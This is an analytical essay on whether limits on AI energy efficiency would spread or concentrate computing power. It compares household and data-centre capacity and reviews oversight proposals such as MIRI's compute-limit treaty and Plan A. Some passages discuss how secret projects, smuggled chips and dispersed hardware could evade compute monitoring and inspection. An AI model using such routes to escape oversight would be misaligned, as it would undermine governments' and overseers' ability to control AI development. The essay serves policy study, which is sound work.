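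*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), a more recent article on the model-hosting site Hugging Face, compares the best open-weight models that could run on the most expensive MacBook Pro. The best one available in May 2024 scored 10 on the Artificial Analysis index, and the best one two years later scored 47, while the laptop's maximum memory stayed at 128 gigabytes. Better models made the same amount of memory far more useful, although the newer model fits only in a heavily compressed form, which can make it less accurate. The article describes the gain as intelligence doubling every 10.7 months, but a score of 47 does not mean 4.7 times as much intelligence as a score of 10.

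Local AI has some benefits even when it is less capable than the models in data centres. Dunnmon and colleagues point out that people who run a model on their own device can keep sensitive information there, and that the model keeps working during a network failure or a cyberattack on a data centre. If the owner has a copy of the weights, the supplier also can't raise the price or withdraw the model. A person might reasonably accept a model that is a year out of date in return for these benefits.

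### Idle laptops as national capacity

Dunnmon and colleagues make the case for local hardware at the level of a whole country. They call the total intelligence that a country can deploy its Gross Domestic Intelligence (GDI):

GDI = intelligence per watt × the smaller of (power available for AI, power the installed chips can draw)

They measure intelligence per watt at a fixed response time, to avoid rewarding slow chips. They say China has too few chips to use its available power, while the United States has too little power to run its chips because American companies cannot connect new data centres to the grid fast enough.

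Local devices are already connected to the grid. Dunnmon and colleagues estimate that Americans own 70 to 80 million PCs and Macs with AI chips, most of which sit idle for much of the day. Using them would add 30% to 40% to the country's capacity for running models and, they estimate, raise GDI two- to fourfold for single questions. Since capacity would rise by at most 40%, more than half of the improvement must come from higher intelligence per watt, which software achieves by sending easy questions to small models. Data centres could run those small models too.

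The proposal also leaves the hardest questions to frontier models in data centres. It would spread the computing more widely, but the company supplying both those models and the software that sorts the questions would keep considerable control.

Once intelligence per watt reached a ceiling, a country could raise its GDI only by adding chips and power. Dunnmon and colleagues want the United States to rely on efficiency because China is expanding its power supply quickly. If Chinese chips reached the same ceiling, the United States would lose its efficiency advantage, and the country that built more power stations and chip factories would lead.

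### A ceiling per watt is not a ceiling on watts

Owners, like countries, can buy more power. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle as the largest AI data centre in November 2026, at about 1,037 megawatts, followed by SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts. The table shows how many brain-equivalents each amount of power could support at 20 watts apiece.

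| | Power | Brain-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop | 100 W | 5 |
| Household | 1 kW | 50 |
| Colossus 2 | 946 MW | 47 million |
| New Carlisle | 1,037 MW | 52 million |
| Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin, planned for 2028 | 2,263 MW | 113 million |
| All data centres, average for 2024 | 47 GW | 2.4 billion |

The last row uses an International Energy Agency estimate of 415 terawatt-hours for 2024, which Florey cites in *The Backyard Is Not the Frontier*. The agency expects about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, an average of 108 gigawatts. That would support 5.4 billion brain-equivalents, or about two for every three people.

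These figures assume that the chips reach the ceiling, run at full capacity and do nothing else. The total for all data centres also includes cooling and ordinary computing such as email and video. Epoch's estimates for single sites cover only the computing hardware, and about 80% of them fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so New Carlisle might support from 37 to 73 million. These uncertainties are small compared with the difference between a household and a data centre, which is a factor of about a million.

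Reaching the ceiling would not change that millionfold ratio, but it would let the household do more. If a brain-equivalent needed 20 kilowatts, New Carlisle could run 52,000 of them and a household with 1 kilowatt could not run even one at full speed. At 20 watts, the household could run 50, for about $880 a year in electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. This would spread power widely if "power" means being able to get expert help without anyone's permission, but the ratio matters more if it means influence over other people.

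Households acting together could use more electricity for computing than the data centres do. About 47 million households, each using 1 kilowatt around the clock, would match what all the world's data centres consumed in 2024. But they would first have to buy the chips. They would also rarely want all their machines to work on the same task, whereas the owner of New Carlisle can assign 52 million brain-equivalents to one task with a single decision.

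Spreading intelligence evenly does little to guarantee that power is spread evenly. Every person has a brain, so biological intelligence is about as dispersed as it could be, but power is much more concentrated because some people have the money and organisation to direct the work of thousands of others. Brain-equivalents would make directing work on that scale easier, because the owner of a data centre needs only chips and electricity, rather than the consent of thousands of workers.

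Large companies can already run AI systems in numbers like these, though not systems that can do everything a person does. Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) estimated in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* that OpenAI had enough hardware for tens of millions of digital workers, but only on a narrow set of tasks. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* summarises a newer estimate that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once on frontier models, or billions on efficient open models. The same efficiency gains that let a household run its first capable agent also let the largest hardware owners run billions more.

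### Wider access and higher performance

Pilz, Heim and Brown explain in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) how cheaper AI can spread and still leave the leaders ahead. They adapt a distinction from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker et al., 2020). When efficiency rises, more people can afford a given level of performance (the access effect), and everyone gets higher performance for the same spending (the performance effect).

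Training a program to recognise images with 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. That opened the task to almost anyone, but people who could still spend $1,000 could train a much better one. Pilz and colleagues write about training, but the same reasoning applies to running a finished model.

Epoch's data on gaming GPUs show both effects. In late July 2025, a Qwen model that fits on one such GPU scored 53 on the Artificial Analysis index. OpenAI's o1, the best model in the data when it came out in December 2024, scored 52. That level therefore reached home computers in less than eight months. Eight days after the Qwen model came out, OpenAI released GPT-5, which scored 69.

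The performance effect weakens when better performance stops being useful. Programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a large company gains almost nothing from a better one. A device that obeys a fixed list of spoken commands does not become more useful when it learns rare words. Pilz and colleagues conclude that in such cases smaller developers catch up and the leaders slowly lose their advantage.

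This reasoning supports dispersal only if there is a ceiling on performance, which is different from a ceiling on efficiency. Suppose a system's score rises by 10 points with every tenfold increase in electrical power or efficiency. At the same efficiency, a household with 1 kilowatt scores 30 and a data centre with 1 gigawatt scores 90.

| | Household | Data centre |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 30 | 90 |
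| Efficiency rises 100-fold and then stops | 50 | 110 |
| Efficiency rises 100-fold, but no score can exceed 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Efficiency rises ten-million-fold, but no score can exceed 100 | 100 | 100 |

If only efficiency has a ceiling, the gap between the household and the data centre stays at 60 points permanently. A ceiling on performance lets the household catch up, but only if efficiency keeps rising long after the data centre has stopped benefiting from it. If both ceilings exist and efficiency stops rising after the first 100-fold gain, the household stays at 50 permanently.

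A ceiling on intelligence per watt therefore ends the access effect along with the performance effect. Whether power has dispersed by then depends on whether the AI a household can run is already capable enough for the work that matters. Someone who hopes for decentralisation should want efficiency to keep rising for as long as possible.

### One mind or fifty million

Many everyday tasks, such as help with a tax return or a foreign-language contract, need only one competent adviser, and a second would add little. If a home machine can do such work as well as a data centre, no company can charge much more for it than the cost of owning the machine. Data-centre owners could still sell a lot of this work, because batching questions and using their chips all day lowers their costs, but they could not make people depend on them for it.

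Epoch estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year, across five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. At a ceiling on intelligence per watt, this decline would slow to the rate at which cheaper chips and electricity reduced costs.

Adding researchers helps, but less than proportionally. Trammell (2026) contrasts research with ordinary production in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. A manufacturer that doubles all its inputs can at least double its output, but two research teams that make the same discovery have produced only one discovery. The value of 52 million AI researchers therefore depends on how well their owner can divide problems among them and combine the results.

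Experimental compute matters too. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a formula in which unlimited AI labour would speed up software research only about 30-fold if the supply of compute stayed the same. With equal weights for labour and compute, which give roughly that maximum, the formula is

research speed = (½ × labour^−0.2 + ½ × compute^−0.2)^−5

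where labour and compute both start at 1. With compute fixed, 50 researchers would make progress 4.9 times as fast as one, and 52 million would make progress about 28 times as fast. A millionfold advantage in minds would shrink to less than sixfold in speed.

That would help households, but the owner of New Carlisle would also have far more compute for experiments. In the same formula, an owner with a million times as much labour and compute makes progress a million times as fast. Trammell's argument gives reason to doubt that real research would speed up that much. The large owner's advantage is probably between these extremes, and even an advantage near the lower extreme could decide who makes a valuable discovery first.

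Contests are different because no level of performance is good enough if a rival's is higher. Pilz and colleagues give the example of automated trading, where a tiny advantage in speed lets one trader take a profit before the others. If speed rises in proportion to power, a household with 1 kilowatt could run one mind at 50 times human speed. A trading firm could use a megawatt to run one mind at 50,000 times human speed, if the hardware allowed. Lawsuits are contests too, but running more minds probably helps less in them, because after a while more readers of the same documents find nothing new.

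In cyber defence, the number of brain-equivalents available could matter a great deal. If checking the most widely used software for flaws took a million hours of expert work, a household's 50 brain-equivalents would need about 2.3 years. New Carlisle's 52 million would need little more than a minute, assuming they could divide the work perfectly. Pilz and colleagues expect that large developers could use this kind of capacity for defence even after smaller ones had caught up in performance. An attacker with a data centre would have the same advantage and could use it to look for a single unfixed flaw.

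Extra power might also make individual systems more intelligent. Fifty average people cannot replace one outstanding mathematician, and a single system that draws 100 kilowatts might produce ideas that no number of 20-watt systems would reach. A household could not run such a system at a useful speed. Even the investor Tunguz, who predicts that data centres will become personal, expects the cloud to remain essential for long reasoning, the hardest technical fields and work that benefits from scale. Unless performance itself stops rising near human level, the most valuable AI may always need more power than a home can supply.

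### Chips, models and customers

Even at the ceiling, households would still depend on companies for their hardware. Epoch AI found that four chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory in 2025, and a similar share of the advanced packaging that joins memory to processors. Home computers mostly use simpler parts, but a brain-sized network would still need a lot of memory. Wccftech's *Agentic AI Pushes CPUs to Pack 400 GB of Memory* reports that Samsung expects the memory shortage to be worse in 2027 than in 2026. Data centres can usually pay more than households for the same memory.

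A ceiling might weaken this control over time. Companies now replace their chips every few years partly because newer ones do more work per watt. If chips stopped improving, old ones would stay useful, and second-hand machines would accumulate. More manufacturers could also catch up with a design that no longer changed. Household buyers would benefit unless large owners bought the extra supply.

Large owners of computing hardware seem able to grow without better efficiency. Since August 2024, the record for computing capacity at a single AI data centre has doubled every seven months, or grown about 3.3-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. The energy efficiency of GPUs doubles about every 2.7 years, or grows 1.3-fold a year. On those trends, adding chips and power would have raised the record about 2.5-fold a year even if efficiency had not improved.

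Few households could expand their computing power as the largest cloud companies have. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) reports that these companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, and that demand for AI output is growing much faster than supply. A shortage makes idle laptops more valuable, but the companies with the most chips profit far more. Ownership is still less concentrated than it could be. Epoch estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025.

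Training could also move to local hardware, but only if learning becomes much more efficient. Even if chips reached 5 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule, the central estimate for the brain, a household with 1 kilowatt would need almost 13 years to repeat GPT-4's training run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. New Carlisle would need six and a half minutes. If algorithms also learned as efficiently as a person, who uses about 10²⁴ FLOP in a lifetime by Forethought's estimate, the household could train a model in less than eight months.

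Until then, people at home depend on developers who publish their weights. Open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones by only a few months, but no developer has to keep publishing. Pilz and colleagues note that the leading companies have already stopped explaining their algorithms. At a ceiling, a single release could have lasting effects, because nobody could make the model obsolete with a more efficient one. Its knowledge would still go out of date, and refreshing it would take new data and some training.

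Data might favour either companies or households. A company with millions of users can learn from their questions and from its model's mistakes, whereas a household sees only its own. But if most people ran their models at home, companies would lose much of that information.

The last obstacle to local hardware is that customers may stay with the products they already use. Pilz and colleagues warn that early leaders can keep their position after they lose their performance advantage, for example by building a model into those products. In 2023 Google put its chatbot into its search engine and office software, which gave users a reason to stay even if another model was just as good. A person who owns a machine that runs 50 brain-equivalents may still leave most of the work to the model that came with their email account.

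### Who gains when efficiency stops rising

The claim would hold if efficiency kept rising until an affordable home machine could do most of the work people care about well enough. A developer would also have to publish a model of that quality, and manufacturers would have to sell chips and memory to anyone at close to cost. Large owners would still dominate trading and other work where scale matters, but they would have trouble charging much for ordinary mental work or refusing it to people they disliked.

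If efficiency stops rising before home machines are good enough, or if the most valuable work depends on how many AIs can run and how fast, a ceiling would entrench whoever already has the most chips and electricity. It would also remove the main way smaller developers have competed. Chinese companies have stayed within months of the American leaders on a fraction of the hardware, largely by getting more out of each chip. At a ceiling, a company with a tenth of the leader's chips can run only a tenth as many AIs and can't make up the difference through efficiency, while the leader can spend its profits on more data centres.

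Efficiency already matters more than power consumption in one comparison between leading data centers. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that New Carlisle has more power capacity than Colossus 2 but less computing capacity. If their chips were equally efficient, New Carlisle would lead on both.

Limits on total electricity use could restrain the largest owners even if a ceiling on efficiency did not. Dunnmon and colleagues cite figures showing that local opposition in the United States has led companies to cancel $18 billion of data-centre projects and delay another $46 billion. But they also cite an estimate that the American grid could supply nearly 100 gigawatts more to data centres that cut their use slightly when demand peaks. With hardware at the efficiency ceiling, that could run another five billion brain-equivalents.

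Scarce grid connections make homes more attractive places for AI hardware. Florey describes a plan by the electrical company Span, with Nvidia and the housebuilder PulteGroup, to attach liquid-cooled AI servers to the outside of houses. The homeowner gets a battery, a better electrical panel and perhaps cheaper electricity. But the servers are part of someone else's data centre, and the homeowner controls neither the models they run nor the income from them.

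## What dispersed AI would mean for oversight

Most proposals for overseeing AI assume that a few organisations own nearly all the hardware that matters, as they do at present. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that five American cloud companies hold over 70% of the world's AI computing power, and that Google alone holds about a quarter. Oversight would become harder if capable systems could run on ordinary devices, and much harder if they could also improve themselves there.

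### Limits on training and research

The research institute MIRI has drafted a treaty that depends heavily on counting compute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The ban is strict, since training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times the upper limit. The treaty would also bar anyone from keeping more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025), or their equivalent, outside a monitored site.

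At their peak speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴. An owner could therefore exceed the limits in secret, but only slowly. Better algorithms would weaken that protection by reducing the compute needed for a given capability. If that requirement falls threefold a year, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today will take 10²² in just over four years. At the much faster rates of catch-up progress that MIRI estimates, the same reduction would take 13 to 20 months.

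Forethought estimates that an algorithm that learned as efficiently as a person would need about 10²⁴ FLOP, which is also the draft's upper limit. Byrnes expects a brain-like system to need 2 × 10²² FLOP, or about two weeks on the 16 chips. The draft would require approval for that run, but inspectors would have no large site to find.

For this reason, Scher and colleagues would restrict research as well as training. They worry about sudden drops in the compute needed as well as the steady threefold decline. The transformer, they note, cut it by a factor of 7.2, about two years' progress at once. Methods other than deep learning might need far less hardware still. Without limits on research, they argue, consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that governments could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try.

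Scher and colleagues consider a research ban enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Governments would interview these people, encourage whistleblowers and check that permitted training runs used only approved methods. But this also relies on expertise being concentrated. An AI system that could do the research would make the same skills available on any machine able to run it. They therefore want the halt to begin before such systems exist. If it begins later, governments would also have to control how people run finished models, which would be more invasive. There may not be much time left, since Claude already leads some of Anthropic's research under supervision.

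Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their proposed treaty has drawbacks. The world would forgo useful AI, perhaps for decades, and the United States would give up its technological lead. Inspections could leak secrets, industry and financial markets would lose money, and governments could abuse their new powers. Scher and colleagues argue that the present course carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence might leave between one and ten people in charge of it. They also admit that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

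### Chips, evaluators and treaties

Governments already struggle to track specialised chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, despite American export controls. The median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's total compute. That is enough for more than 41,000 clusters of the size that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored.

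Export controls would do little about capable AI on laptops, which people buy everywhere. But only a few companies can make advanced chips, so governments could limit their output or make them change the design of consumer chips. Either measure would take many years to have much effect, because people would keep using the devices they already own.

Inspectors would also have a good chance of noticing very large numbers of copies on one site, since 50 million brain-equivalents would draw a gigawatt even at 20 watts each, but they could not stop a household from running 50. A ceiling on intelligence per watt would make it easier to maintain a limit on a site's power use, because the amount of AI that could run on a given number of megawatts would stop growing once efficiency stopped rising.

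Evaluators can study a company's AI research only if the company gives them access. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that the automation of AI research will happen "almost entirely behind closed doors" at the leading American laboratories, which is a good reason to place evaluators there. METR needed months and several staff to study Anthropic alone, so nobody could do the same for thousands of small developers. Evaluators at the leading companies would still give everyone else a warning. Models that run on home computers have trailed the best models by roughly a year or less on benchmarks, so a dangerous capability found in a laboratory this year might reach home computers next year. But there would be no such warning if a small group found a better method first.

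Agreements between states also weaken as the number of capable developers grows. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. An agreement between the two countries, without global enforcement, would probably last a couple of years before the next developer caught up. As the compute required falls, more countries become capable developers, and eventually so do universities and small companies. States could still promise to police their own citizens, and could sanction states that did not, but they would find it harder to prove that they had kept the promise.

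### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, also known as Plan A, tries to slow AI down without stopping research or leaving a few companies in charge. It is a recommended future, told year by year, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported its release in July. The blogger Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains the main steps in *Introducing Plan A*:

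1. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips.
2. They locate the existing chips, of which the plan's authors expect them to find 98.5%.
3. They move the chips to data centres that each side can audit.
4. Companies keep training better models there, below a limit on capability that both governments raise together.
5. In the mid-2030s, when AI systems match the most brilliant people, the governments pause further progress and use those systems to work on making AI safe.

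By the plan's estimate, a secret project with the missing 1.5% of chips would need more than ten years to produce an intelligence explosion.

MIRI's draft would restrict dangerous research, but Plan A would publish it. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* favours making almost all algorithmic secrets, experiments and training runs visible. Companies would then have less reason to race for discoveries that their rivals could copy. Because chips are easier to guard than ideas, governments would steer companies towards making progress through larger training runs.

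But publication also helps anyone who cheats. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's authors, estimates that secret projects could use 38% of all progress under full research transparency, compared with 7% under strict secrecy. The 38% figure assumes that half of progress comes from algorithms and data, and that about two thirds of that half leaks.

Alexander accepts that the deal would become impossible once a university department's hardware could train a dangerous AI, because anyone might be hiding a few scattered machines. Ordinary devices are a more distant worry. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* cites the plan's estimate that training one frontier model would take 5% to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world. If production of consumer hardware neared double its present level, governments might cap it or require chips that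 cannot train AI. At current growth rates, production would reach that level in the mid-2030s.

Counting devices has the same weakness as counting FLOP. If the compute needed to train an equally capable model fell to a third each year, then after five years training one would take only about one device in every 2,500 to 5,000. Plan A would slow algorithmic progress, so the decline might be slower. The plan also assumes that sudden breakthroughs are rare. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* includes a comment that new designs needing far less compute than the frontier uses seem to appear rarely. Byrnes expects such a design, and if he is right, publishing all research could help tens of thousands of groups find it.

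The plan's supporters expect it to have substantial drawbacks. Alexander thinks it would move the chip industry from about the 50th percentile for strictness of regulation among American industries to the 95th. Buyers of consumer hardware might pay a temporary tax. After 2030, the two governments would also ban the training of new open-weight models, which he calls a real loss of freedom. People could keep the models they already had, but home users would stop getting better ones.

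The deal might not last, either. *Five counterintuitive insights* cites an estimate by its author's colleague that the deal has about a 50% chance of collapsing or seriously degrading within ten years, and puts the risk from a secret project at around 20%. A collapse could leave the world worse off than if there had been no slowdown, because both countries would have built many more chips in the meantime. The plan would address this by putting American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where their owners could not easily defend them and would destroy them before leaving.

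*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A includes no procedure for settling disputes short of that destruction. It also warns that if most of the economy runs on AI, a government with physical access to the data centres could read almost everything. Under Plan A, companies would delete some consumer conversations, but the strongest guarantee would cover only 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide, while up to 100 billion would have no such protection. A government could easily adopt the monitoring without the privacy protections.

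One of the plan's authors replied that it would still work reasonably well without the ban on open-weight models and with far more private use. This concession suggests that governments could tolerate people running capable AI at home as long as they monitored the largest concentrations of chips.

### Whether dispersal is safer

George Hotz, a programmer who became famous for unlocking the iPhone, thinks that attempts to restrict AI create the main danger. In a debate with Connor Leahy, who founded the AI safety company Conjecture, he said he was afraid of a few people having superintelligence when he did not, rather than of superintelligence itself. He compared this to a chicken farm, where one man rules all the chickens because he is more intelligent. He also worried that one organisation could acquire 51% of the world's compute. He was drawing an analogy with an attack on a cryptocurrency,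 in which whoever controls most of the computing power can rewrite the record.

Hotz's solution is open-source AI, including a personal system that would protect its owner from manipulation by others. Open models would provide such a system, but they would not change who owns the chips. Google would still have a quarter of the world's AI compute if everyone had the same software, and a single owner could still gain a majority.

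Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, made a different proposal, which Simon Willison (2026) quotes on his technology blog. Howard was criticising Anthropic, which had just announced hidden limits on how much its Claude Fable 5 model would help people developing frontier AI. Anthropic soon withdrew the policy after an outcry from researchers. Howard suggested that the laboratory with the best model should not use it for frontier research, while everyone else should have access to it. He said that the frontier would then stop advancing "by definition". Howard argued that a company calling for a slowdown should begin with itself, though he does not want to slow self-improvement and would prefer to open it up to as many people as possible.

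Howard's rule would not necessarily stop the frontier from advancing. Suppose laboratory A has the best model and laboratory B uses it to build a better one. B may not use the new model for its own research, but A may, so the two can keep overtaking each other. The rule would do more to narrow the leader's advantage than to slow progress. Someone would also have to check how the leading company used its model internally, so the rule would work best while there were few companies to check.

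Leahy shares some of Hotz's fear of concentrated power, but he thinks uncontrolled AI is the more immediate problem. He argues that a much better algorithm might run on a phone, and that publishing dangerous knowledge would help the people most likely to misuse it. Scher and colleagues add that some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, favour the attacker. Even where defenders could eventually win, as they might in computer security, attackers may get the new tools before defenders have repaired the old systems.

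The risk added by each extra owner depends on how many attacks defenders can stop. Suppose each owner of a dangerous system independently has a 1% chance each year of attempting something catastrophic, and every attempt succeeds. With ten owners, the chance of a catastrophe that year is about 10%. With 1,000, it is almost certain. If defenders stopped all but one attempt in 10,000, the risk from 1,000 owners would fall to about 0.1%. Hotz said it was unclear whether AI favours attack, as nuclear weapons do, or defence, as encryption does. But his remedy works only if defence is strong, because his personal AI has to protect him from everyone else's.

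Oversight also depends on how fast AI improves. Hotz expects ability to rise smoothly, which would give other owners time to keep up with the leader and defenders time to prepare. Howard's proposal also relies on gradual progress, since sharing a model balances power only if others can use it before the leader pulls away again. Scher and colleagues fear that automated research could go from human-level to far superhuman systems within months or a few years. The owner of a large data centre might then leave everyone else behind, however widely older models had spread, unless the research needed only a few machines, in which case nobody would know whom to watch.

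Plan A aims for something between one dominant owner and millions of unsupervised ones. It predicts that by 2035 about ten AI companies, spread over three to six countries, would each have at least a quarter of the leader's compute. Those companies could limit one another's power and would still be few enough to inspect. Alexander is less confident, because a government could adopt the ban on open-weight models without the requirement to share research, and so concentrate the power that the plan is meant to spread.
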